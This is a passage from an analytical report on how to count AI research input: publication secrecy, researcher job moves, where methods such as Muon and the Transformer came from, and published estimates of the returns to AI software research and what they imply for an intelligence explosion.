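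Google DeepMind restricted its papers later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers found it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques or work that might expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field. One of its researchers told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (quoted in Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

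The restrictions extend well beyond these two companies. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and open-sourced the code for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose training data size or training duration for several of their largest models.

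Secrecy biases citation counts because a laboratory can keep reading outside work after it stops publishing its own. Suppose the invented laboratory whose papers cite group U 600 times and group V 400 times publishes 100 papers. Fifty are about language models, and each cites U ten times and V twice. The other fifty each cite U twice and V six times. If the laboratory withholds 40 of the language model papers, its citations to U fall to 200 and those to V fall to 320.

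The per-paper citation method would then cut the pool from 1,000 to 520 and raise V's share from 40 to 62 per cent, although the laboratory reads and uses the same research as before. Measured research input would grow too slowly, and the estimate of r, the returns to research, would be too high. Dividing by the number of papers the laboratory publishes corrects most of the fall, since outside citations per paper drop only from 10 to 8.7. It does not correct the mix, which now reflects the research the laboratory considers safe to reveal.

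Secrecy at rival laboratories is different because it reduces what there is to read. If a rival's research stock grows by 0.85 log points a year, delaying every paper by six months leaves the published part about 35 per cent smaller than it would have been. After the first six months, the published part grows as fast as before, so a fixed delay has no lasting effect on the growth rate that r depends on. Permanent secrecy about a growing share of research would slow the pool's growth for as long as the share kept rising.

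Some of the apparent decline in publishing may be due to companies publishing elsewhere. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies have moved from conferences to technical reports on their own websites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If a report has a full reference list, analysts can still see what its authors read, provided their database includes the report.

### From universities to companies

Researchers' job moves are easier to track than what they read, because a researcher who stops publishing still has an employer. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to confidential American employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working outside universities rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019.

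Industry's share of AI papers rose much less over roughly the same period, from 27 to 32 per cent. Together these figures imply that an industry researcher wrote about 40 per cent as many papers as a university researcher at the start and only 22 per cent as many at the end. A count of papers would therefore increasingly understate company research.

Akcigit and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed individuals. After a permanent move to industry, researchers published 65 per cent fewer papers a year than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. They obtained 530 per cent more patents, but from a low base, and their chance of patenting in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Such moves add to the hiring company's research but reduce the published research available to everyone else.

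The growth in moves came mainly from young researchers joining firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to be in this group, so the results apply more to established technology companies. The sample also excludes people who had never published a paper, including many of the engineers who build frontier models.

Companies seem to use papers to decide whom to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to a top technology firm in the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. The Information (2026) reported a constant line of young AI PhDs at OpenAI's booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning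 in Seoul in July 2026. So even if nobody at a laboratory uses a paper, its ideas can still get there, because the paper helps the laboratory find the person who wrote it.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. That is a small fraction of the 258,000 published in 2024, but the missing papers are probably better than average. Jurowetzki and colleagues, in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. Their later papers were less novel and less cited. Their work may have got worse, or their new employers may have kept the best of it secret.

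The flow of new AI PhDs into companies has recently levelled off. In 2011 about 41 per cent of them joined companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) notes that by 2023 Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson put the figure at 70 per cent. According to the latest AI Index figures, quoted in Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, the share fell from a peak of 77 per cent in 2022 to 62.75 per cent in 2024. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22 per cent over those two years. For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, but about 77 joined companies in both years and the additional graduates stayed in academia.

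Laboratories that grew quickly in those years must therefore have hired a larger share of the PhDs going into industry, or more people from other backgrounds. If the average recruit now brings in less university research than before, headcount overstates the growth of research input, and the estimate of r is too low.

### Between laboratories

People also carry knowledge from one laboratory to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 (Fortune, 2025). The data company Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan reports that of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June.

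DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left, down from 12 in the spring of 2023. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2 per cent of the leavers but only 15.6 per cent of the joiners, which Zeki describes as a net loss of expertise. At two arrivals per departure, however, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, so their number grew even though their share of its research staff fell.

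Contracts can slow this flow. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes agreements that kept some DeepMind staff from joining competitors for months, with up to a year of paid leave for senior researchers. By the time they start work elsewhere, some of their knowledge may be out of date. Until then they do no research for either laboratory, so a headcount should leave them out.

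Job moves could also supply spillover weights that do not depend on publications. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps moves between employers in 2022 and compares them with a baseline. The baseline divides the AI staff who left each sector among destinations in the same proportions as other staff who left. Applied to laboratories, this method would show which pairs exchange researchers unusually often, but not how much knowledge each researcher brought.

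A researcher's move from one frontier laboratory to another does not change the laboratories' combined headcount. If the move leads the two laboratories to duplicate less of each other's work, the gain appears in the Jones equation as a higher λ (the effect of adding researchers), not as more research input.

### Counting the same person twice

Whether an analyst can count both a recruit and the recruit's earlier university years depends on the kind of series. Suppose a doctoral student spends five years in a university group and then joins a laboratory. With depreciation at 15 per cent a year, those five years contribute about 3.7 researcher-years to the group's research stock when the student leaves. Each year at the laboratory then adds one researcher-year to the laboratory's stock. The analyst can include both stocks because they cover different years of work.

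It is harder to decide whether the 3.7 researcher-years should move into the laboratory's stock too. If the laboratory's weight on the group is 0.30, its external pool already includes 1.1 of those researcher-years. The recruit knows things that never appeared in a paper, which is a reason to raise the weight on those years, perhaps as far as 1. That would add at most 2.6 researcher-years. Adding the full 3.7 without reducing the pool would count 1.1 of them twice.

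A current headcount should include each person only once. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff, and an analyst counts as outsiders the 10,000 other people who have published in the past three years. If the laboratory hires 200 of those outsiders, the total should stay at 11,000. But the recruits can remain on the list of outside authors for up to three years because of their old papers, and counting them twice would make the total 11,200.

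That error is under 2 per cent, and an analyst can remove it by matching names. The weights cause a bigger problem. If each outsider counts as a tenth of an insider, the total before the hiring is 1,000 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 2,000. Afterwards it is 1,200 + 0.1 × 9,800, or 2,180. Measured research input rises by 9 per cent with no new researchers, because each recruit now counts ten times as much. The full increase is real only if joining the laboratory makes people's work ten times as useful to it. The gain is probably much smaller for someone who had already been publishing methods that the laboratory used.

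### How quickly frontier results spread

Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. The time these open-weight models take to match the best closed models is a common measure of how fast frontier results spread. The performance gap between open and closed models has narrowed, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*.

The lag does not measure how much outsiders contribute to the frontier. If outsiders had no ideas of their own but copied every result within three months, the lag would be three months. Universities could also supply half of the ideas in frontier models while the best open-weight models stayed two years behind because their developers had less computation. Some open-weight developers are not outsiders, either. Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models, as has the Chinese company Alibaba, which produced 11 of the notable models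 of 2025.

If competitors can match a laboratory's results within a few months, the private depreciation rate of its research is high. But a short lag is no reason to raise the social depreciation rate, which is the rate used for an external research pool.

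## Where the methods inside frontier models came from

Citations and job moves show which ideas could have reached a frontier laboratory. A more direct approach is to list the methods in a finished model, identify who invented each one, and measure how much computation it saves. Developers of open-weight models publish enough detail for the first two steps, and small experiments can measure some of the savings.

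### Who invented the methods in two open models

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 methods behind Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Barnett attributes 29 of the methods to companies and seven to universities.

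Many of the methods developed by companies came from outside the company that used them. Barnett lists 17 methods for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek developed five, other companies nine and universities three. An analyst measuring DeepSeek's own research would therefore count 71 per cent of the methods as coming from outsiders, while one measuring all company research would count 18 per cent. For frontier laboratories as a group, the share lies between these figures, because some of the other companies were not training frontier models.

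The best-known methods have varied origins. The Transformer came from Google, so it was an outside idea for every other laboratory. AdamW, long the standard optimiser (the rule that turns each batch of training text into changes in the model's weights), came from a German university. FlashAttention, a faster way to do the Transformer's central calculation, came from an American university. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, came from computer vision, so counting only language researchers would miss the people who developed them. DeepSeek itself developed DeepSeekMoE, which activates only part of a model for each word, and group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method used after pre-training.

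Inventors can also change employers. Jianlin Su created rotary position embeddings, which encode each word's position in a text. Barnett attributes them to a Chinese company in 2021. By early 2025 Su was working at Moonshot AI, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models.

Barnett points out that DeepSeek is more likely to cite its own work than other people's, so the true share of outside methods may be higher. Closed models are a bigger gap in the evidence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable lists. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns in the field.

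A list of origins also leaves out the work of adapting a method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek adopted hyper-connections, a wider form of residual connection that another team had published in 2025. Training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. If each layer amplified its signal by 5 per cent, 60 layers would amplify it almost nineteenfold. DeepSeek's own staff had to fix this before the company could use the method at scale. They required the numbers in each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal.

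### Muon, from a speed contest to trillion-parameter models

The optimiser Muon has an unusually well-documented history. For each matrix of weights, an optimiser computes a matrix of proposed changes, in which a few directions usually dominate. Muon makes the strengths of the directions roughly equal. If the matrix of proposed changes is USVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S holds the strength of each direction, Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ. For example, strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become close to 1. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

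David Carlson and colleagues published a version of Muon's basic idea in 2015. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried another in 2022 and found that a well-tuned older optimiser beat it. In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse recommended the fast approximation. The programmer Keller Jordan then developed Muon with them and four others, in an open online contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Jordan's first account of Muon left out the 2015 work, but a later revision added it. Tracing the method back only to 2024 would give the earlier researchers no credit, though it is unclear how much their work helped.

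In October 2024 Muon improved the contest's speed record by 35 per cent. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon. This is better evidence than most optimiser papers offer, because anyone who could tune AdamW well enough to beat Muon could have taken the record by switching back. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also reports matching GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with $175 of computation. But nobody knew whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters, or how to spread its calculations across a large cluster.

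Moonshot answered much of this about four months later. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. Some weights kept growing until the computer's number format could no longer represent them precisely. Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and Muon again outperformed AdamW.

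The second problem was that the size of Muon's changes depended on the matrix's shape. In a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change is 1/√max(A, B), so it is a quarter as large when the longer side is 16,000 as when it is 1,000. Moonshot multiplied each change by 0.2√max(A, B). This removed the dependence on shape and made the changes about the size of AdamW's, so engineers could reuse their AdamW settings.

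Moonshot also had to write new software. AdamW treats every weight separately, so each processor can update its own slice of a matrix, but Muon needs the whole matrix. In Moonshot's version, processors gather the slices, calculate the full update and keep only the part they need. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the computation. Moonshot trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and released its code.

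Moonshot deserves only part of the credit for the repairs. Liu and colleagues note that other people were adding weight decay to Muon and discussing the scaling problem at the same time. Without Moonshot's work, someone else might have published the same fixes a few months later.

Other laboratories then built on the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error, and that the Chinese company Zhipu AI adopted Muon for its GLM models. DeepSeek used Muon for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek kept both of Moonshot's changes, altering only the constant, which it lowered from 0.2 to 0.18.

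*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further refinement: applying Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units inside a Transformer layer. Moonshot and Zhipu have also tested this. Vlado Boza, one of Muon's original developers, had already found during the contest that Muon worked better on some attention matrices when they were kept separate than when they were joined. All the laboratories named here publish their methods. We don't know whether the closed laboratories use Muon.

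Toolmakers have since made Muon easier to adopt. The programming library PyTorch includes it and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's. NVIDIA offers several ways to distribute it across chips, including one that avoids communication between them by treating each chip's block of the matrix separately, which slightly changes the calculation. Jordan had estimated that Muon would add only 0.5 per cent to the computation for a model with 405 billion parameters, but *Dion* (2025) points out that this assumes no chip repeats another's work, and Moonshot's software could not avoid such repetition.

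The original Muon publication lists seven authors, and Moonshot's report lists 28. Author counts are a poor measure of hours worked, but adapting the method clearly took a substantial team. This adaptation is an example of absorptive capacity. The credit is as hard to divide as in Cohen and Levinthal's model, because Moonshot would not have had this gain without the contest, and the contest version alone would have delivered less of it at scale.

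The size of the gain is still in dispute. Moonshot estimates that it is roughly twofold, but fzliu's *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Optimizers Reveals Limited Speedup Over AdamW* carefully compared ten optimisers and found that the speed-up shrank as models grew, to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. It attributed earlier, higher figures partly to poorly tuned versions of AdamW. In larger tests, of up to about 5 × 10²² operations, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon consistently matched or outperformed AdamW and benefited more from large batches of text. In log points, a gain of 1.1 times is 0.10 and a twofold gain is 0.69, so the credit due to everyone involved differs sevenfold between the two estimates.

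### How much each method matters

A statistical study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the contributions of many methods at once in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped in an older component, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Rotary position embeddings were 1.44 times as efficient as the original way of encoding position. SwiGLU, a newer form of the simple function inside each layer, was 1.17 times as efficient as the older form. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a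 difference of less than 5 per cent.

The gains from individual components do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, the loss was 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold loss implied by the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. An analyst who credits each inventor with the result of a separate ablation will therefore assign more total credit than there was progress.

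They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, which language researchers commonly used before 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the part of the error that training can remove. This part fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is the amount of computation. A hundredfold increase in computation thus removes about 35 per cent of it for a Transformer and 27 per cent for an LSTM.

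Because of this difference, the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and it reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. A second change also mattered more at scale. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed in their Chinchilla work that developers following earlier advice from Jared Kaplan and colleagues were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Correcting the balance gave a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 budget.

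All the other methods in the calculation together contribute a further factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of that total. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger, which may reflect better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small methods that nobody has measured.

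The total is uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments to a 2023 budget tens of thousands of times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also had little published guidance on scaling LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs would narrow the gap. Their finding that two changes explain most of the measured progress held up in these checks.

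### Counting methods or weighing them

The next table lists seven methods with Barnett's estimates of the computation used in their original experiments and Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of their gains at 2023 scale.

| Method | Where its inventors worked | Operations in original experiments | Efficiency gain | Log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 352× | 5.86 |
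| Chinchilla scaling | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7× | 1.31 |
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | British university | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.68× | 0.52 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Chinese company | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.44× | 0.36 |
| SwiGLU | Google | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.17× | 0.16 |
| RMSNorm (keeps signals at a steady size) | British university | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.09× | 0.09 |
| AdamW | German university | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 1× | about 0 |

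Universities invented three of the seven methods, or 43 per cent, but account for only 7 per cent of the log points. Most of the difference is due to the Transformer. Without it, the universities' share would be 25 per cent. These figures are rough. The gain for byte-pair encoding comes from other people's research on tokenisation in general, and Gundlach and colleagues considered it too uncertain to include in their total. AdamW scores nothing because it is compared with Adam, its very similar predecessor.

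The weighting can also reverse a ranking. British universities have two methods in the table and DeepMind has one, so a simple count puts the universities ahead. Measured in log points, DeepMind leads by 1.31 to 0.61. But Gundlach and colleagues' formula for DeepMind's method, the Chinchilla correction, gives a gain of only about 1.07 times, or 0.07 log points, for a training run of 10¹⁸ operations. The universities therefore lead again for small models if their gains are the same at every scale. An analyst who measures software efficiency by the compute needed to match an old, small model will credit different people than one who looks at the newest models.

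Some useful methods do not appear in efficiency figures. Barnett classifies 13 of the 36 methods as doing mathematically the same calculation faster, with less memory or across more chips. FlashAttention is one of them, and universities produced two others. Like faster chips, these methods save time and money but leave software efficiency unchanged, so their inventors belong in the research input only if the measure of progress includes these savings.

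### Does outside work fail at frontier scale?

One argument for giving outsiders little weight is that their methods may not work in frontier models, which use far more computation than outsiders have for tests. Muon's early difficulties support this argument, as do the many optimisers that researchers announced as improvements on AdamW but nobody went on to use.

Barnett's data suggest that the problem is getting worse. Excluding methods that needed almost no computation, the number of operations in the original experiments grew 2.5-fold a year. Twelve of the 36 methods took more than 10²² operations, and universities led the work on only one of those, a study of training data. If the trend continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which few universities could provide.

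But the Transformer, the most valuable method in the table, took little computation to invent. Its inventors used a single machine with eight graphics processors, and their total computation was less than a three-hundredth of the 2023 training budget. The Transformer's advantage then grew with scale, so small experiments can understate a method's value as well as overstate it. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or on eight H100s.

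These figures cover only the experiments in the original papers. They leave out failed attempts and the later work of showing that a method holds up at scale, which for Muon included all of Moonshot's tests. An outsider may be able to afford to invent a method but not to test it at scale. The objection therefore supports making the weight on outside research depend on how much testing and repair a laboratory can do, as absorptive capacity implies, but it doesn't justify a weight of zero.

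Lists of adopted methods include only successes, so they can't be used to determine how much weight outside research should get. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 published methods and adopts one. The list will include that method but not the other 19 or the staff who tested them. The average value of the 20 methods is much lower than that of the one adopted, although a published failure can still save other researchers time.

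Both studies also cover only pre-training, but some of the largest recent gains came from methods applied after it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an improvement as big as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes their emergence to OpenAI and DeepSeek. If most such methods now come from frontier laboratories, a weight based on the pre-training methods of 2014 to 2024 would give outside researchers too much credit today.

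## Existing AI research series and the returns they imply

Each estimate of r (the returns to research) below counts one group of researchers in full and leaves everyone else out, rather than giving outside researchers a partial weight.

Erdil and colleagues counted the authors in a research field. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill counted a field's papers and separately made an estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute. Forethought drew on the author counts and added a much broader count of American programmers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used the headcount of frontier laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues combined the inputs that a laboratory pays for.

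| Source | Population | Unit | Period | Input growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, vision | Deep learning researchers in computer vision | Authors | 2012–2022 | 0.64 (implied) | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Researchers in the field | Authors | 2015–2019 | 0.46 (implied) | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Contributors to one chess program | Tests per day | 2013–2024 | about 0.2 | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) |
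| Forethought, algorithms in general | American programmers and computer science graduates | Jobs and degrees | 1970–2014 | about 0.07 | about 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | Deep learning research in computer vision | Papers | 2010s to early 2020s | about 0.7 (implied) | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Ho and Whitfill, language | Deep learning research on language | Papers | 2010s to early 2020s | about 0.5 (implied) | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
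| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | One laboratory | Staff and computation | 2022–2025 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Tadepalli | Frontier laboratories | Staff | Since late 2022 | 0.86 | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A typical frontier laboratory | Staff and computation, weighted by cost | About 2023–2025 | 1.10 | 1.0 |

Growth is in log points per year. The rates marked "implied" are published software progress divided by the published ratio of the two growth rates or, for Ho and Whitfill, by r. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, except those for chess and Tadepalli, which are 95 per cent.

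Most of the intervals for r include 1, so these estimates cannot show whether automated research would speed up. The series for laboratories grow fastest and give central values of r close to 1, while most of the field-wide series grow more slowly and give higher central values.

### Authors, papers and chess tests

Erdil and colleagues took rates of software progress from earlier studies and counted authors in OpenAlex, a public database of scholarly papers. In computer vision, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every nine months, so efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year. They counted everyone with a paper that OpenAlex labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". The published figures imply that the number of these authors rose almost 600-fold in ten years.

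Some of that growth probably came from established vision researchers who entered the count when they took up deep learning. Dropping the deep learning label would therefore give a slower-growing series and a higher r.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each field. They began with a prior distribution that gave r a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, then updated it on that single observation. For vision, the range shrank to between 0.82 and 2.42. This looks more precise than it is, because nobody can use one observation to check whether the Jones equation fits or whether the study counted the right researchers. The central estimate of λ in vision was 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.7. That is hard to believe if researchers duplicate one another's work, although r can still be about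 right if the errors in λ and β offset each other.

The estimates for two other fields rest on weak data. The central estimate of r was 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, and 3.5 for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Nobody had measured the rate of progress for SAT solvers, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that efficiency doubled every two years. They based this on an earlier study, which had found that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware.

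Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the findings, places more weight on computer chess, where the researchers had frequent data on both progress and effort. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day on the platform where contributors to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, try out proposed changes. This measure avoids having to decide who is an insider, because a proposal counts wherever its author works, but it leaves out research that contributors read about and borrowed.

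The chess data also show a problem with estimating r by dividing one growth rate by the other. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, but the full statistical model gives 0.83. The shortcut assumes steady growth, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks, and the fitted model implies that progress was otherwise slowing. Under steady growth, λ times the growth of effort would equal β times the growth of efficiency. With λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, the first is 0.09 a year and the second is 0.26. All the laboratory estimates in the table rely on this shortcut.

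Forethought started from the author-based estimate for vision and warned that the number of researchers may not match the true research input, for example because average researcher quality may have changed or a different headcount may have been more suitable. It also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds, whose efficiency typically improved by 28 per cent a year. Between 1970 and 2014, American programming jobs grew 12-fold and bachelor's degrees in computer science grew 25-fold, though very few of the people counted ever worked on improving an algorithm. Measured in log points, the growth in jobs implies an r of 4.4 and the growth in degrees implies 3.4.

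Forethought then allowed for gains that the efficiency data miss, such as better fine-tuning and new capabilities, each of which might double r. It reached a best guess of 1 to 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 assuming a fixed stock of hardware. These adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as most of the differences between the series in the table.

Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead of authors, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. Chan and colleagues describe this series as a count of authors, but that was the earlier method. For vision, Ho and Whitfill used the same two OpenAlex labels as Erdil and colleagues, and their central estimate was 1.26, compared with Erdil and colleagues' 1.44. If the rest of the data were the same, the number of papers must have grown faster than the number of authors. For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's interval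 ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

Industry researchers have been publishing fewer and fewer papers per person, so a paper count grows too slowly and makes r too high. Ho and Whitfill also point out that a count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. Adding every vision paper would bring in a lot of work unrelated to language models.

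Epoch AI's GATE, a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes 50,000 researchers. Estimating r requires a growth rate, which this figure doesn't provide.

### Staff and computation at the laboratories

For OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill combined two inputs. From 2022 to 2025, staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year and spending on computation by about 1.3. They estimated that a one per cent increase in computation raises research input by 0.67 per cent, which leaves 0.33 for staff:

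g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

With software efficiency growing at 1.1, r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

The figure of 0.67 comes from OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent about $1 billion on computation for research and $700 million on salaries, so computation made up 59 per cent of the total. Leaving out staff who do no research and including pay in shares raises this to about 75 per cent. Because both inputs grew quickly, the choice between these percentages has little effect on r, which is 0.99 at 59 per cent and 0.93 at 75 per cent.

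Whether to include computation matters more. Staff growth alone would give an r of 1.29. Adding computation lowers it below 1, to 0.96, even though the same organisations are counted. That figure is the return to staff and computation together, so the return to extra researchers would be lower if the number of computers stayed fixed.

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI to become able to do more research tasks and its running efficiency to improve quickly enough. The second condition is that r exceeds 1, with efficiency measured mainly by the computation needed to run a model rather than train one. Tadepalli sets efficiency growth at 0.92 and staff growth at 0.86, the average of OpenAI's 0.85 and a figure of 0.88 for AI laboratories more generally. These values give an r of 1.07.

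Tadepalli's r is sensitive to small changes in either number. Ho and Whitfill also describe AI companies as almost doubling their staff each year, a log growth rate of just under 0.69, which would raise r to at least 1.33. The headcounts cover all employees, and Cunningham and colleagues note that total headcount may not track the number of researchers. If laboratories hired salespeople faster than scientists after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, research staff grew more slowly than total staff, and the estimate of r is too low.

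The efficiency figure has a different problem, which is that its periods do not match that of the staff data, as Tadepalli acknowledges, and its organisations do not fully match either. Half of its weight comes from the falling price of running open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025, and the other half from studies of training, which mostly cover the decade from 2012. Many open-weight models come from developers whose employees are not in the headcount.

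### Why one small uncertainty share is misleading

Tadepalli randomly drew values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, and both conditions for an explosion held in 49 per cent of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the growth of research input would remove only 11 per cent. A reader could easily conclude from this that it hardly matters which researchers are counted.

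But the simulation did not include a field-wide count. It let input growth vary between 0.64 and 1.15, with growth in laboratory headcount as the middle value. The upper limit is Ho and Whitfill's combination of staff and computation at OpenAI. The lower limit is the same proportional distance below the middle and does not come from any other group of researchers. In an appendix, Tadepalli gives growth of about 23 per cent a year, or 0.21 log points, for research and engineering staff across the sector. That is far below the simulation's range and would give an r of about 4.4.

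The variance of the logarithm of r is the sum of two variances, one for each growth rate. In Tadepalli's simulation these are about 0.16 for efficiency and 0.03 for research input, so research input accounts for 15 per cent of the total. Extending the range for research input down to 0.21 would raise its variance to roughly 0.24 and its share to about 60 per cent. This treats sector-wide staff as at least as plausible a measure as laboratory staff, which many people would dispute. Still, the choice of which staff to count could easily be the largest source of uncertainty about r.

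### The missing academics

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their OpenAI estimate leaves out research done elsewhere, and argue that this probably makes r too low. OpenAI more than doubled its stock of computation in a year. Companies have also acquired a growing share of the world's large computing clusters, and universities have produced a falling share of notable models. Staff and computation therefore probably grew more slowly at universities than at the laboratories, so including universities would raise r.

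Measures of research across the AI field have grown much more slowly than OpenAI's staff, which grew by 0.85 log points a year. The number of AI publications grew by only 0.08 log points a year between 2013 and 2024. Sector-wide technical staff grew by 0.21 a year, and Ho and Whitfill's own count of language papers implies growth of about 0.5.

The argument is weaker for outsiders who work at other frontier laboratories. Some of OpenAI's rivals started later and grew faster from a smaller base, and leaving out a faster-growing group makes r too high. This bias is probably small, because Tadepalli's figure for laboratories in general, 0.88, is close to OpenAI's.

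The academic data also provide little information about the years since ChatGPT's release, when many researchers moved into work on language models. If the number of academics doing relevant work grew as fast as the laboratories did in those years, leaving the academics out did not bias r. Nobody has published a count that would show whether it grew that fast.

Ho and Whitfill also object that outside methods may not work at frontier scale. This changes the size of the bias, but a laboratory-only series still gives too low an r as long as outsiders contribute something and their effort grows more slowly than the laboratories' does. Muon began in an open contest and then needed substantial work at Moonshot, which is a reason to expect that outsiders' contribution is neither zero nor equal to that of insiders.

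The gap between 0.96 for OpenAI and 1.89 for language papers does not give the size of the bias, because the two estimates also cover different years and measure effort differently. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates of r come from a period when computation was growing very quickly. Some of the progress that analysts credit to researchers may have come from larger experiments, which would make r too high. The OpenAI calculation does include computation, although it leaves out the academics.

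### Weighting inputs by what they cost

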